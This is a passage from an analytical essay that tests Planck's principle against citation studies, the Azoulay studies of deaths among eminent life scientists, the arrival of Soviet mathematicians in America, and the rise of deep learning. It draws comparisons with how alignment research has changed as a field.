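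That decline averages less than a fifth of a percentage point per year. The founders of alignment research have been working in it for only about 25 years, so at the same rate, career age would explain a gap of roughly four points between them and the newest entrants. Nobody has shown that the rate applies to alignment research, but an effect of this size could not account for a deep division of opinion.

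Cui, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, studied citations by 1.1 million researchers across all fields who had each published at least ten papers over twenty years or more. Over a forty-year career, the average age of the works a researcher cites rises from eight years to twelve. The work a researcher cites most often typically dates from just before their own first paper. Older researchers also return more to familiar topics and work less on the popular topics in their field.

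Scientists cite modestly older work as they age. The change over a typical forty-year career is smaller than the difference between mathematicians, who cite work that is on average 12.7 years old, and computer scientists, who cite work that is on average 7.1 years old. Mathematicians cite older work because proofs stay useful for longer, not because mathematicians are more closed-minded.

Other citation studies differ on when the change begins and what it means. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) found that, among professors who published between 2000 and 2007, the literature they cite starts to get older only once they reach 41. It interprets this as a sign that older professors have moved away from the research front. Milojević (2012), in *How are academic age, productivity and collaboration related to citing behavior of researchers?*,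 separated references to old, foundational works from references to the past ten years of research. Senior authors cited more foundational works, but within the past ten years of research, they cited the newest work about as much as their junior colleagues did. Scientists may therefore cite more classics as their careers go on without becoming less familiar with new work.

Cui and colleagues make the stronger claim that ageing scientists defend old ideas against new ones. They used a computer model to classify 236 million citations by purpose and found that critical citations go disproportionately from older authors to younger ones. But they counted as critical any citation the model labelled "contrast or compare", a category that would include a sentence merely noting that two laboratories measured different values. The result shows that older scientists more often contrast or compare their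 work with that of younger ones, but not necessarily that they reject it.

The same team, joined by Yiling Lin, published *Aging and the narrowing of scientific innovation* in *Science* in May 2026. The study covers 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020. It distinguishes novelty, which means connecting ideas for the first time, from disruption, which means replacing old ideas with new ones (Steimer, 2026, *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*). Scientists' work becomes more novel but less disruptive over their careers.

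The measure of disruption relies on how later papers cite a given paper. Let *a* be the number that cite it without citing any of its references, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite only its references. The disruption score is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

A score near 1 means later authors cite the paper instead of the work it built on, while a score near −1 means they almost always cite both. Among 64,385 scientists with careers of at least forty years, the chance of producing a paper in the top tenth by this score fell with career age in every field.

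James Evans, one of the team, told Steimer that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them". Nautilus' *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time?* (2026) concluded from the study that Planck may have been right.

The evidence does not support such strong conclusions. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) point out that a paper can get a positive score from only three later papers, if two cite it without citing its references and one cites both. Using the team's own data for 2010, they found that Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares of disruptive papers, at 57.5 and 56 per cent, while China had 26.9 per cent. Authors in all three countries had an average career age of between five and six years, so youth cannot explain the difference. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the score may partly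 reflect authors in small or poorly funded research systems citing local work in place of internationally known work.

Larrègue and Gingras also challenge the study's evidence on retirement. After 1994, American universities could no longer force professors to retire. According to the *Science* study, this caused American scientists to cite older work than British scientists did. The estimated difference is statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it is about 0.3 years. Larrègue and Gingras repeated the comparison with a different database covering 1995 to 2024 and found almost no difference. American scientists' references were 10 years old on average, and British scientists' were 9.9.

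The criticism of the disruption score is convincing. The score's decline over a scientist's career may still be a real pattern in citations, but calling it a loss of revolutionary ideas requires evidence about what the papers contain.

Another result from the same study concerns gatekeeping more than age. Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news site, reports that the team compared preprints with the versions journals later published and found that older reviewers push younger authors towards older references. A reviewer who asks for a citation may be correcting an oversight or defending a favourite theory, and readers cannot tell which from the age of the reference.

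*Old and Connected versus Young and Creative*, a study of biomedical research, finds that younger scientists are more open to new ideas. But overall, ideas spread furthest when the people who propose them are in mid-career, because scientists at that stage are more central in professional networks. Young scientists' own ideas do best among people close to them, who tend to be young too. A field with only young members might therefore be receptive to new ideas but lack the connections to spread them widely.

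None of these studies tests how people respond to a disputed theory. Most new ideas in biomedicine have no opponents. A laboratory that keeps its old method for reading DNA after a faster one appears may accept that the faster one works but lack the money for new equipment or not need the extra speed. Similarly, a geologist who spent the 1970s mapping fossils in one valley could have accepted plate tectonics without mentioning it in a paper. Anyone who attacks a new theory in print has to cite it, so an opponent's references may look more up to date than those of someone who accepts the theory but doesn't write about it.

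Citation databases can show that scientists' habits become somewhat more settled with age. To find out whether older scientists resist a particular theory, someone still has to read what they wrote about it, as both Messeri and the team of Hull, Tessner and Diamond did.

### The ideas that never won a following

Evolution, oxygen, quantum theory and plate tectonics were all eventually accepted, which is largely why anyone studied how scientists received them. This may bias the results. If senior scientists keep an idea they dislike out of journals and lecture courses, few people will adopt it. Historians will have little reason to study its reception, and it will not appear in a sample like Messeri's. The cases they do study will be those in which older scientists were willing to listen or failed to stop the idea, so the historical record would make older scientists look more open than they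 are.

Whether continental drift supports Planck's principle depends on when the dispute is said to have begun. Earth scientists changed their minds within five years of the decisive evidence. But about forty years passed between the attacks on Wegener in the 1920s and his partial vindication, long enough for most of his original critics to retire. Someone who dates the dispute from the 1920s could reasonably claim it as support for Planck.

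However, those critics had good reasons for doubt. Trefil notes that Wegener had no convincing mechanism for moving continents, and that parts of his theory were false, such as the claim that the continents' average elevation would increase over time. The theory that scientists accepted in the 1960s was different. It had a mechanism, and it was supported by data from the ocean floor that nobody had in 1925. Missing evidence probably caused much of the delay, although a friendlier reception might have led someone to look for that evidence sooner.

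Failed ideas provide a partial check on this bias. In the 1960s, Soviet chemists reported a dense, syrupy form of water, later called polywater, and laboratories in several countries worked on it until it turned out to be ordinary water with impurities. Nintil reports that Diamond also examined this case, in 1988, and found that young scientists were no more likely to believe in polywater than older ones. But polywater attracted a following before it failed, so the case provides no evidence about ideas that older scientists stopped at the outset.

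Sulloway's collection also includes ideas that have not lasted well. Psychoanalysis shows the strongest relation between youth and acceptance that Nintil reports from the collection, but it has since lost most of its standing in scientific psychology. If older scientists were right to doubt much of it, the openness of younger scientists was partly a readiness to accept mistakes. A lower rate of acceptance among older scientists therefore does not by itself show that they are holding a field back.

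The bias towards successful theories also matters less for the succession claim than for the other two, because successful theories are the right ones to test it on. For both evolution and plate tectonics, most of the scientists whose views we can follow changed their minds within about a decade. But a sample of successful theories cannot show how many good ideas established scientists kept out, and neither can the ages of the scientists who accepted those theories. Azoulay and colleagues approached this question by examining fields in which a leading scientist had died unexpectedly early.

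## What happens to a research field when a leading scientist dies?

Pierre Azoulay, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has led two studies of what happens after an eminent life scientist dies. An early death usually has nothing to do with the state of the research, so later changes in the field are better evidence of the scientist's influence than a comparison of fields with and without a dominant figure. Such a comparison would show little about that influence, because able scientists tend to go where the research is already promising.

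### What collaborators lose

The earlier study, *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008), a working paper published in a journal in 2010, covered only the dead scientists' co-authors. It identified 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003 while still active in research. They died at 57 on average, and each had published with about 47 other faculty members. The study compared these co-authors with similar scientists whose own eminent co-author was still alive.

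After a leading scientist died, co-authors' output, weighted by journal standing, fell by about 8 per cent. Their output on papers written without the scientist fell by about 5 per cent. The decline grew over the following years with no sign of recovery, so grief is an unlikely explanation.

Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas. Output fell by about 17 per cent among the quarter of co-authors whose research overlapped most with the star's, and by 6 or 7 per cent among the rest. Those who had worked with the star most often or most recently had only small extra losses, which were not statistically significant. This suggests that the main loss was not of a partner with skills the co-authors lacked. The loss of a patron also seems an unlikely explanation, because the damage was no worse where the star had ties to the panels that award grants at the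 National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, and the star's former students did no worse than other co-authors.

They ended by suggesting that when one circle of collaborators shrinks, another may grow to take its place, in which case their results would support Planck. But they had no data on anyone outside the circle, so this remained a conjecture until Azoulay tested it with two other economists.

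### How the larger study worked

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) began with 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5 per cent of the American profession, chosen for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of the national academies. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants. The study calls these deaths premature only because the scientists were still working. Their median age at death was 61, and the oldest was 91.

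The team then defined each scientist's field using the "related articles" feature of PubMed, the American government's database of biomedical papers. This feature compares the words in titles and abstracts and the subject keywords that professional indexers assign. Citations and co-authorship would have been poor guides, since the study was meant to measure how these changed. The team started with every paper on which the star was last author in the five years before death, because the last author in the life sciences is normally the head of the laboratory. For each of these papers, the papers that PubMed listed as related made up one subfield.

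Ira Herskowitz, a biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, died of pancreatic cancer in 2003. He was last author on 12 papers in his final five years, and each defines one subfield in the study. One of these subfields grew from a 1998 paper in *Science* on how budding yeast forms spores, for which PubMed found 72 related papers. Their authors included people who had worked with him and people he may never have met.

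The study identified 3,076 subfields for the 452 scientists. Each subfield had an average of 76 papers at the time of the scientist's death, and half of all pairs of subfields for the same scientist shared no papers. A "field" in this study is therefore closer to a single research question than to a discipline such as genetics.

Just comparing a subfield before and after a star's death would be misleading, because output in a typical subfield rises to a peak and then declines whether or not anyone dies. So the team also compared the dead stars' subfields with 31,142 matched subfields, each built around a paper by an eminent scientist who had not died. Each of these papers appeared in the same journal and year as the dead star's paper, had a similar number of authors and citations, and had a senior author within five years of the star's age. One match for Herskowitz's yeast paper was a paper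 on hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson.

The method for comparing the two groups, difference-in-differences, sets the change in the subfields that lost a star against the change over the same years in the matched subfields. If output falls from 10 papers a year to 7.6 where the star died, and from 10 to 7 in the matched subfields, the first group now produces 8.6 per cent more than it would have if it had declined as fast as the second (7.6 divided by 7). Every "rise" in this study is relative in this sense. In the raw data, the number of papers by people who had never worked with the star fell in both groups after the date of death, but less steeply where the star had died.

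The full model also allows for the subfield's age and the calendar year. The expected number of papers in subfield *i* in year *t* is

exp(β₀ + β₁·Afterᵢₜ + β₂·Afterᵢₜ·Diedᵢ + f(ageᵢₜ) + δₜ + γᵢ)

Here After equals 1 in the years following the death and 0 before, with matched subfields taking the date of the death they are matched to. Died equals 1 only for subfields that lost their star. The term δₜ accounts for whatever affects all subfields in a given year, and γᵢ accounts for permanent differences between subfields. The coefficient β₂ is then the effect of the death, and 100(e^β₂ − 1) converts it to a percentage.

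This comparison works only if the two groups would have followed the same course had nobody died. Nobody can observe that directly, but their output followed similar paths before the deaths. The two groups also had almost the same average number of papers at the time of death (76 and 77), although the team had not matched them on paper counts.

### Collaborators withdraw and outsiders arrive

The team left out the star's own papers and counted as a collaborator anyone who had ever published with the star. After a death, papers by collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. The total rose by 5.2 per cent, which is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. NIH grants followed the same pattern, falling by about 23 per cent for collaborators and rising by about 12 per cent for others. Both effects grew over time.

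The percentages are easy to misread because the two groups differ so much in size. Collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers at the time of death, so their steep fall removes about two papers in every hundred, while the gentler rise among everyone else adds nearly eight. On these averages, the collaborators' decline offsets less than a third of the rise, though Azoulay and colleagues describe it as largely offsetting the newcomers' extra output. However, the estimate for total output is too imprecise for anyone to be confident that it rose at all.

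A disproportionate share of the extra papers became highly cited. The table shows the change in papers by non-collaborators, grouped by how often they were cited relative to all biomedical papers from the same year.

| Citation rank | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% (not significant) |
| Second quarter | +1% (not significant) |
| Third quarter | +3% (not significant) |
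| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 per cent | +38% |

The last figure comes from a coefficient of 0.320. The proportional increase is large, but papers of this rank are rare, and an average subfield contained little more than one when its star died. Still, the steady increase from one row to the next is unlikely to be noise, and it is evidence against the idea that a death merely makes room for mediocre work that the star had been right to discourage.

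Most of the extra papers came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's existing rivals. Most of these newcomers had already published elsewhere, so they were not beginners. *The Social Abduction of Science* (2021) treats every insider in one field as an "outsider" to all the others.

These subfields are so narrow that a biologist who had spent years on one yeast protein would count as new to a subfield about another. The team therefore also measured newcomers' earlier work against all of a star's subfields together, and the result held. People moving between the star's own topics can't explain it, but people arriving from neighbouring topics in which the star had never worked still could.

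The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on different sources. The number of their papers that cited nothing from within the subfield rose by about 14 per cent, while the number that cited at least some of its work did not rise. Papers that cited recent work increased by 7 per cent, with no increase in those that relied on older work. Papers that cited the star also increased, by 8 per cent, about half the 16 per cent increase among papers that did not.

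The newcomers did not necessarily prove the star wrong. When Azoulay and colleagues rated the new papers with a version of the disruption score, they found the rise concentrated in the middle of the range, with no clear increase among the most disruptive papers. Larrègue and Gingras's doubts about such scores apply here too, so this is weak evidence either way. But there is no sign in the study that star scientists had been defending false theories that collapsed after they died.

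### What kept outsiders away?

Azoulay and colleagues found that few of the stars had the formal power to keep outsiders away by rejecting their papers and grant applications. Only three of the 452 stars sat on an NIH grant panel in the five years before death, and another three edited journals. Leaving these six out barely changed the results. The philosopher of science Kevin Zollman told Undark, in *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019), that researchers find it "very comforting to imagine there's some evildoer behind the scenes" when a journal turns them down.

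The count for grant panels may be too low. *Superstar Extinction* reports that five of its 112 stars (4.5 per cent) sat on NIH review panels over a period of the same length, so the two studies presumably define membership differently. Either way, few stars held such posts. But a star without a post could still obstruct other scientists by recommending rejection in dozens of the confidential reports that journals request from leading specialists. The study has no data on who reviewed which papers.

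Azoulay and colleagues favour another explanation, that outsiders stay away because they do not want to challenge a dominant scientist. An outsider choosing a project may expect to be compared with the star, or to find few readers who want a second opinion on the subject, and so work on something else. This can happen without the star doing anything or even knowing that the outsider exists.

If this is right, the deaths of the most eminent stars should attract the most newcomers. The team split the subfields in half by several measures of the star's eminence. For stars with above-median citations, they also split the subfields by how close-knit they were and by how much influence the star's collaborators had. The table shows the change in non-collaborators' papers in each half, and "n.s." means not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

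| Measure used to divide the subfields | Lower half | Upper half |
|---|---|---|
| *All stars* | | |
| Star's number of papers | +6% (n.s.) | +12% |
| Star's citations | +4% (n.s.) | +13% |
| Star's NIH funding | +1% (n.s.) | +18% |
| Star's share of the subfield's papers | +7% | +13% |
| *More eminent stars only* | | |
| Similarity of the subfield's papers | +22% | +7% (n.s.) |
| Share of citations that stay within the subfield | +17% | +10% |
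| Tendency of authors to work in closed groups | +14% | +7% (n.s.) |
| Collaborators' number of editorials | +16% | +9% (n.s.) |
| Collaborators on NIH panels | +14% | −8% (n.s.) |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | +19% | +9% (n.s.) |

Every row fits the explanation. More newcomers arrive after the death of a more eminent star. Fewer arrive when the subfield is close-knit, or when the star's collaborators write many editorials (the team's proxy for editing a journal), sit on grant panels or hold much of the funding. So the surviving collaborators may have protected some subfields from outsiders, even though the stars themselves rarely controlled funding or journals.

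The evidence in each row is much weaker than the overall pattern suggests. A significant result in one half and a non-significant one in the other does not show that the halves differ, because both estimates are uncertain and their ranges may overlap. Azoulay and colleagues report no statistically significant differences for the three measures of how close-knit a subfield is. They describe the results on collaborators' influence as consistent but not always significant. For the measures of eminence, a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that only the funding gap, if any, is too large to be explained by chance.

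The team also warns that all of these are correlations. A death may be close to random, but eminent stars are not randomly assigned to subfields. The funding result in particular has a simpler possible explanation. When someone with several large grants dies, the NIH may fund other people to study the same questions, and newcomers may enter because the money is available, regardless of the star's reputation. The team did not ask newcomers why they entered or others why they stayed away. Deterrence is a plausible reading of the table, but the team infers it mainly by ruling out formal control.

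The two studies' results on gatekeeping can both be true because they concern different behaviors. *Superstar Extinction* tested whether stars helped their friends get resources, and found no sign of it. The later study tested whether stars kept outsiders from entering the field. A scientist may contribute ideas to close colleagues and still discourage outsiders from joining.

### Which deaths made the difference

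Most of the rise in newcomers' papers came from the subfields of stars who died relatively young. In the subfields of stars who died at an older age, the effect was small and imprecisely estimated. This is the opposite of what the popular version of Planck's principle, which is about old scientists, would lead one to expect.

Eminence may fade with time, so older stars may have already lost some influence before they died. A scientist of 75 may still publish while former students run most of the research, and outsiders may have already started to enter the field. Someone who dies at 52, at the height of their influence, leaves a larger gap. The study doesn't test this explanation, but either way the result doesn't support the idea that the oldest leaders are the greatest obstacle.

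About half of the 452 scientists died after a long illness, and 41 per cent died suddenly. Sudden deaths are the better test, because a scientist who knows that death is near can prepare a successor, and an illness may slow research well before the recorded date of death. Azoulay and colleagues say that their core results hold for both kinds of death. This is true for the most-cited papers, whose number rose by about 40 per cent in each group. But the rise in papers of all kinds came mainly from the anticipated deaths, and after sudden deaths it was small and imprecise. The finding about highly cited work is therefore better supported than the 8.6 per cent figure that news reports usually repeat.

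### Whether science gains

A field can benefit from newcomers while science as a whole does not. After the star's death, the newcomers published no more papers in total and won no more grants than comparable scientists did. The papers they wrote in the star's subfield replaced papers they would otherwise have written on other subjects. The study shows that the star affected where other people chose to work, but it cannot show that the star's presence had held science back overall, because nobody knows how valuable those other papers would have been.

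*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* became more cautious about this between its 2015 working-paper version and publication. The working paper's abstract concluded that stars "tend to hold on to their exalted position a bit too long". The published abstract drops that sentence, and the conclusion calls the implications for social welfare ambiguous and declines to recommend any policy. It gives two reasons why some gatekeeping might be useful. A new field may need shared assumptions and methods before its results can build on one another, and a leading figure who keeps newcomers out can provide them. The prospect of controlling a field may also encourage scientists to take the risks needed to create one.

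Azoulay and Graff Zivin were a little bolder in interviews, though with different emphases. Azoulay told Lab Manager, in *New Science Blooms after Star Researchers Die, Study Finds*, that stars are not bad for science but "maybe they tend to overstay their welcome". In Inverse's *The Death of a Famous Scientist Breathes New Life Into Their Field*, Graff Zivin mainly denied that they were calling stars bad at all. The caution seems right, because the average star in the sample had published 138 papers, and an account that begins in the last years of such a career leaves out most of what the scientist contributed.

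Azoulay also told the American Economic Association that "the blocked contributors of today will be those doing the blocking tomorrow". If so, a death opens a subfield only temporarily, because the newcomers who write its most-cited papers may become the next figures whom outsiders hesitate to challenge.

### What the deaths say about Planck's principle

These results bear mainly on gatekeeping, one of the three claims that people draw from Planck's remark. They support a modified form of that claim, in which an eminent scientist's presence keeps some outsiders and some highly cited research out of a subfield, but they don't show that stars do this on purpose. *The Social Abduction of Science* goes further, interpreting the findings as evidence of conservative resistance to outsiders' ideas that sometimes gives way "only through death". However, the study observed only that papers appeared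 after a death, not that anyone had resisted them before it.

The study doesn't support the age claim, for the reasons already given. It gives the succession claim some support, but less than its title suggests. Planck wrote of a new generation that grows up with an idea, whereas these newcomers were mostly established scientists from other fields, and many were probably no younger than the people they joined. More importantly, the study counts papers, not opinions, so it can't show how much of the change came from persuasion and how much from replacement.

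The study shows that exit can cause entry, which the accounting identity for persuasion, entry and exit would miss. Suppose 50 people work in a subfield and its star dies. The star's own exit can change the share of people who hold any view by at most two percentage points. If the death then attracts ten outsiders who think differently, the identity counts their effect as entry, although they would not have come if the star had lived. A small exit term therefore doesn't prove that departures were unimportant.

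### Beyond deaths in the life sciences

Eminent scientists also seem to influence the direction of work around them while they are alive. *Don't follow the leader* (2023) concludes that superstars inhibit the innovative potential of researchers around them, even though junior scientists who work with them are more likely to publish in good journals. This finding comes from observed collaborations, not an experiment, so the pattern could also arise because stars attract people who prefer to build on established questions.

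New lines of research can also develop without an outsider or a death. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (2024), which presents its findings as a complement to the study of dead scientists, suggests that mentors can help by encouraging independent thinking. Azoulay and colleagues could easily have missed this route because they counted anyone who had published with the star as a collaborator. A former student who broke with the star's approach and took the subfield in a new direction would therefore appear in the group whose output fell.

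It is uncertain how far the results extend to other kinds of research. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to take over a field where research depends on expensive shared equipment, as in parts of physics, because whoever controls the equipment decides who can work. The closest they came to testing this was to look separately at subfields with many large clinical trials. The effects there were similar in size, but the sample was too small to establish much. They think change may meet less resistance in fields where people work alone or in very small groups. They leave open whether any of this applies to industrial research, where companies choose projects partly for commercial reasons.

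Retirement and resignation differ from death because a scientist who retires or changes jobs may still review papers, advise funders and answer critics. Larrègue and Gingras's comparison of American and British scientists after the end of compulsory retirement provides little evidence about individual leaders or the outsiders they might deter.

Alignment research differs from the biomedical subfields on most of these points. Much of it takes place inside companies and requires costly computing power, and its prominent figures have changed employers or research topics far more often than they have died. It is also young enough that Azoulay and colleagues' argument about the benefits of gatekeeping in a new field applies. In a fast-growing field, many outsiders may also arrive without anyone leaving.

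## What happens when many newcomers enter a field at once?

Alignment research has changed mainly because people arrived, so a sudden influx of researchers is a closer comparison than the deaths that opened up the life-science fields Azoulay and colleagues studied. One well-documented influx followed the collapse of the Soviet Union, when more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians moved abroad and 336 of them settled in the United States.

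### Soviet mathematicians in America

For most of the twentieth century, Soviet mathematicians had little contact with Western ones. The authorities opened their letters and required special permission to publish abroad. The two communities came to specialise in different topics. In the late 1980s American mathematicians published about three times as many papers overall as Soviet ones, but Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers for every American one in integral equations and only 0.06 in statistics.

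Hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to collapse, so American mathematicians had not chosen their topics with Soviet competitors in mind. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), therefore treated the collapse as a natural experiment. They took 29,392 mathematicians who had been active in America before 1990 and measured how closely each one's mix of topics matched the Soviet mix across 63 fields. Their main index of overlap is a correlation, which equals 1 for a perfect match and is close to 0 when the two mixes are unrelated. The expected number of papers by mathematician *i* in year *t* is

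αᵢ + δₜ + g(experienceᵢₜ) + θ·(Afterₜ × Overlapᵢ)

The terms αᵢ and δₜ serve the same purpose as the subfield and year terms in the model of star scientists' deaths, and g accounts for the usual rise and fall of output over a career. The variable After switches from 0 to 1 in 1992. The coefficient θ is the change in yearly output for someone whose topics matched the Soviet ones perfectly, compared with someone whose topics were unrelated.

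The estimate of θ was −0.13, or 2.2 fewer papers over the 17 years to 2008. The average American mathematician published 6.8 papers in that period, so Borjas and Doran describe the loss as around a third. But this figure compares complete overlap with none, and few mathematicians came near complete overlap. Among the ten most prolific Americans, Avner Friedman had the highest overlap index, at 0.63. The average among doctoral advisers was 0.09, for which the predicted loss is 0.2 papers in 17 years, or about 3 per cent.

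The influx therefore had little effect on the typical mathematician but a considerable effect on those who worked on the newcomers' topics. Among the quarter of mathematicians whose work overlapped most with the émigrés', the number of papers in the top tenth by citations fell by about a fifth after 1992. It didn't clearly change among the quarter with the least overlap. Mathematicians with high overlap who wrote papers with an émigré saw neither a fall nor a gain. Working with an émigré may have protected them, or the émigrés may have chosen strong co-authors.

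Younger mathematicians suffered most. Complete overlap made a mathematician about 50 per cent more likely to stop publishing in any given year. It tripled the chance for those with less than ten years' experience, but for those with twenty years or more the increase was about 10 per cent and not statistically significant. On one of the study's other measures of overlap, the effect on the most experienced group was significant, but still far smaller than on the young. Younger mathematicians were also about ten percentage points more likely to change institution if their department went on to hire an émigré, whereas older ones were no more likely to. Those who left such departments generally ended up at much less productive ones.

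Tenure probably explains most of this difference. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, American mathematics departments that grant PhDs grew only from 6,008 to 6,147 full-time faculty with doctorates. With so few new posts, every émigré hired left one fewer for mathematicians who didn't yet have a permanent job.

This is almost the reverse of what Planck described, because established newcomers pushed out younger researchers who were already in the field. The émigrés had published an average of 18 papers each between 1978 and 1991, compared with 7 for the Americans, and slightly fewer of them had started publishing after 1980. Turnover in a topic's membership is therefore not enough to show that a new generation has replaced an old one.

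### Displaced without being refuted

The displaced mathematicians lost posts, journal space and readers, but nobody showed that they had been wrong, and an influx of newcomers does not make a correct proof incorrect. Borjas and Doran point out that a scientist can absorb only so much new work, so when many good papers arrive at once, a paper has to be better than before to get attention. They could not tell whether the people who disappeared from the record had stopped producing publishable work or had failed to find a journal that would take it.

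To see how this affected mathematics as a whole, they used each American mathematician's publication record up to 1991 to predict output for 1992 to 1999. The table compares the predicted and actual numbers of papers per year.

| Group | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with most overlap (top quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans with least overlap (bottom quarter) | 901 | 1,253 |
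| Soviet émigrés | – | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 |

The Americans published about 600 fewer papers a year than expected, and the émigrés made up more than half of the gap. The remaining difference is small enough to be due to chance. Borjas and Doran conclude that American output shrank and the émigrés filled the space. The first claim is less secure than the second, because when they used a different model for 1992 to 2008, the American shortfall was only about 150 papers a year and not statistically significant. In both analyses, the newcomers did not greatly increase the total.

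The effect remained after allowing for separate trends in each of the 63 fields, so it probably didn't arise because the topics that Soviet mathematicians favoured were already going out of fashion. Among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, losses were also larger where more émigrés had settled. Ten countries is a small sample, but a worldwide change in taste would not easily explain this pattern.

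The newcomers also brought knowledge. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* in 1990 that one problem had stumped him for twenty years, and that he had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then learned from a Soviet visitor that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. After 1990 the share of citations in American papers that went to Soviet work roughly tripled. The share going to Soviet papers written before 1990 rose 40 per cent above its earlier trend. English translations of Soviet journals had often been available for decades, so it was apparently the mathematicians' arrival that led Americans to read the older papers.

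It is harder to establish how many incumbents learned from the émigrés. A paper counts as "American" here if it came from an American institution, which would include papers by émigrés who had moved there and cited their own earlier work or that of old colleagues. Some of the rise may therefore have come from these new arrivals rather than from incumbents who were persuaded.

### Why growth can protect famous work

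An influx also produces more papers than anyone can read, which may help works that are already famous. Johan Chu and James Evans examined large fields in 2021. *Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) summarises their finding as "durable dominance", meaning that in large, mature fields, canonical works keep their position and crowd out newer ones. It gives the example of Bradford's 1976 paper on a method for measuring protein, which is still among the most cited in molecular biology.

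Size could have this effect by reducing how much reading researchers share. Suppose every researcher in a field reads 100 of each year's new papers, picked at random. If the field publishes 200 papers a year, any two researchers will have read about 50 of the same ones. If it publishes 5,000, they will have read about two. Researchers in the larger field therefore fall back on older work that everybody read as a student when they want to cite something a colleague or referee will recognise. Real researchers follow recommendations rather than reading at random, which restores some common reading, but recommendations tend to favour authors who are already well known.

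More newcomers would mean more people with fresh ideas, but each idea would have a smaller chance of spreading. A newcomer with a good objection to a canonical work has a harder time in a large field than in a small one, because few people will see the objection, and those who do can't assume that others have. A field could therefore replace most of its members and keep its canon, the opposite of what the succession claim predicts.

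However, researchers may keep citing a canon they no longer believe. An alignment researcher can cite a founding essay on idealised agents in the first paragraph of a paper and ignore it in the rest. It also matters where newcomers come from, because students learn the field's canon, while people who arrive from a neighbouring discipline bring famous works of their own.

### The deep learning takeover

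Machine learning grew very fast and still replaced its canon. Until 2012, most of its researchers preferred statistical methods to neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units whose connections a computer adjusts during training. Neural networks were decades old, but most researchers thought they needed too much computing power and lacked theoretical elegance. In December 2012, a team presented AlexNet, a neural network that made far fewer errors than earlier systems on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, came to dominate the field over the following decade.

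In 2013 Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a conference for deep learning, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), rather than wait for the established conferences to accept deep learning. Several of the founders were already prominent at those conferences. Within a few years ICLR ranked alongside the two older leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. Deep learning's takeover therefore had the backing of established senior researchers, much like the early acceptance in geology of the idea that continents move.

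In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) studied the incumbents. They took the 5,359 researchers who published at least one paper at ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012 and tracked their papers at the same two conferences until 2022. For each year, they used software that represents the meaning of a text to compare a researcher's new titles and abstracts with that person's earlier ones. This gave a "persistence" score from 0 to 100, where a high score means that the new work closely resembles the old.

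After 2013, more persistent researchers were cited modestly less. A persistence score ten points higher was associated with a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower among papers from the same conference and year, and with about 0.28 more papers a year. The citation gap was close to zero until 2015, then grew to about 2.8 points by 2022. It shrank by about a fifth when Bao and colleagues compared researchers only with others working on the same topic, so unfashionable topics don't explain most of it.

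A second method gave weaker support. Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of researchers who had similar records before 2013 but differed in persistence afterwards. The more persistent member of each pair published about 0.8 more papers a year, but the difference in citation rank was only one point and not statistically significant. Neither result suggests that the field shut out people who continued their old work, provided they could still get it accepted. Those who couldn't are missing from the citation figures for the years when they published nothing at these conferences.

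### Converted, gone or outnumbered

The persistence score measures how far researchers moved from their own earlier work, whatever that work was, so it can't show how many users of older methods converted to deep learning. Someone who had kept working on neural networks since the 1990s would score as highly persistent, while a statistician who moved from one traditional method to another would seem to have adapted. Researchers whose earlier work was closer to deep learning had slightly higher persistence after 2013, perhaps because they had less need to change.

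Researchers who started publishing on neural networks had not necessarily changed their beliefs. A researcher may have switched because AlexNet's results were convincing, or because papers on neural networks attracted more citations and students. The second motive was probably weaker in the early years, since staying with other methods had hardly begun to reduce a researcher's citations.

Bao and colleagues also picked out the most distinctive words in each abstract and found that ICML and NeurIPS came to cover the same topics as ICLR. This could have happened because incumbents changed their work, because reviewers preferred deep learning papers, or because newcomers submitted so many of them. Comparing abstracts doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

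Bao and colleagues also conclude that previously successful researchers adapted more slowly, and suggest that such a shift can give lower-status researchers an opening even if no one dies or leaves. The conclusion goes beyond their test. Their model controls for permanent differences between researchers, so it compares each person's years with one another rather than prolific people with less prolific ones. It also covers the whole period from 2003, including the ten years before the shift. They found that researchers stay closer to their earlier work after years when they published a lot, which may be true in any decade.

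The number of sample members publishing at ICML or NeurIPS fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 791 in 2013 and 588 in 2015. Much of the first drop comes from how the sample was built. It included everyone who published there in 2012, even people who never did so before or since, but not people whose first paper there came in 2013. Some members had also moved to ICLR or into company jobs. At least 1,852 of the 5,359, the people in the matched pairs, published at the two conferences again after the shift. Without a similar sample from an earlier decade, we can't know whether the rest left at an unusual rate.

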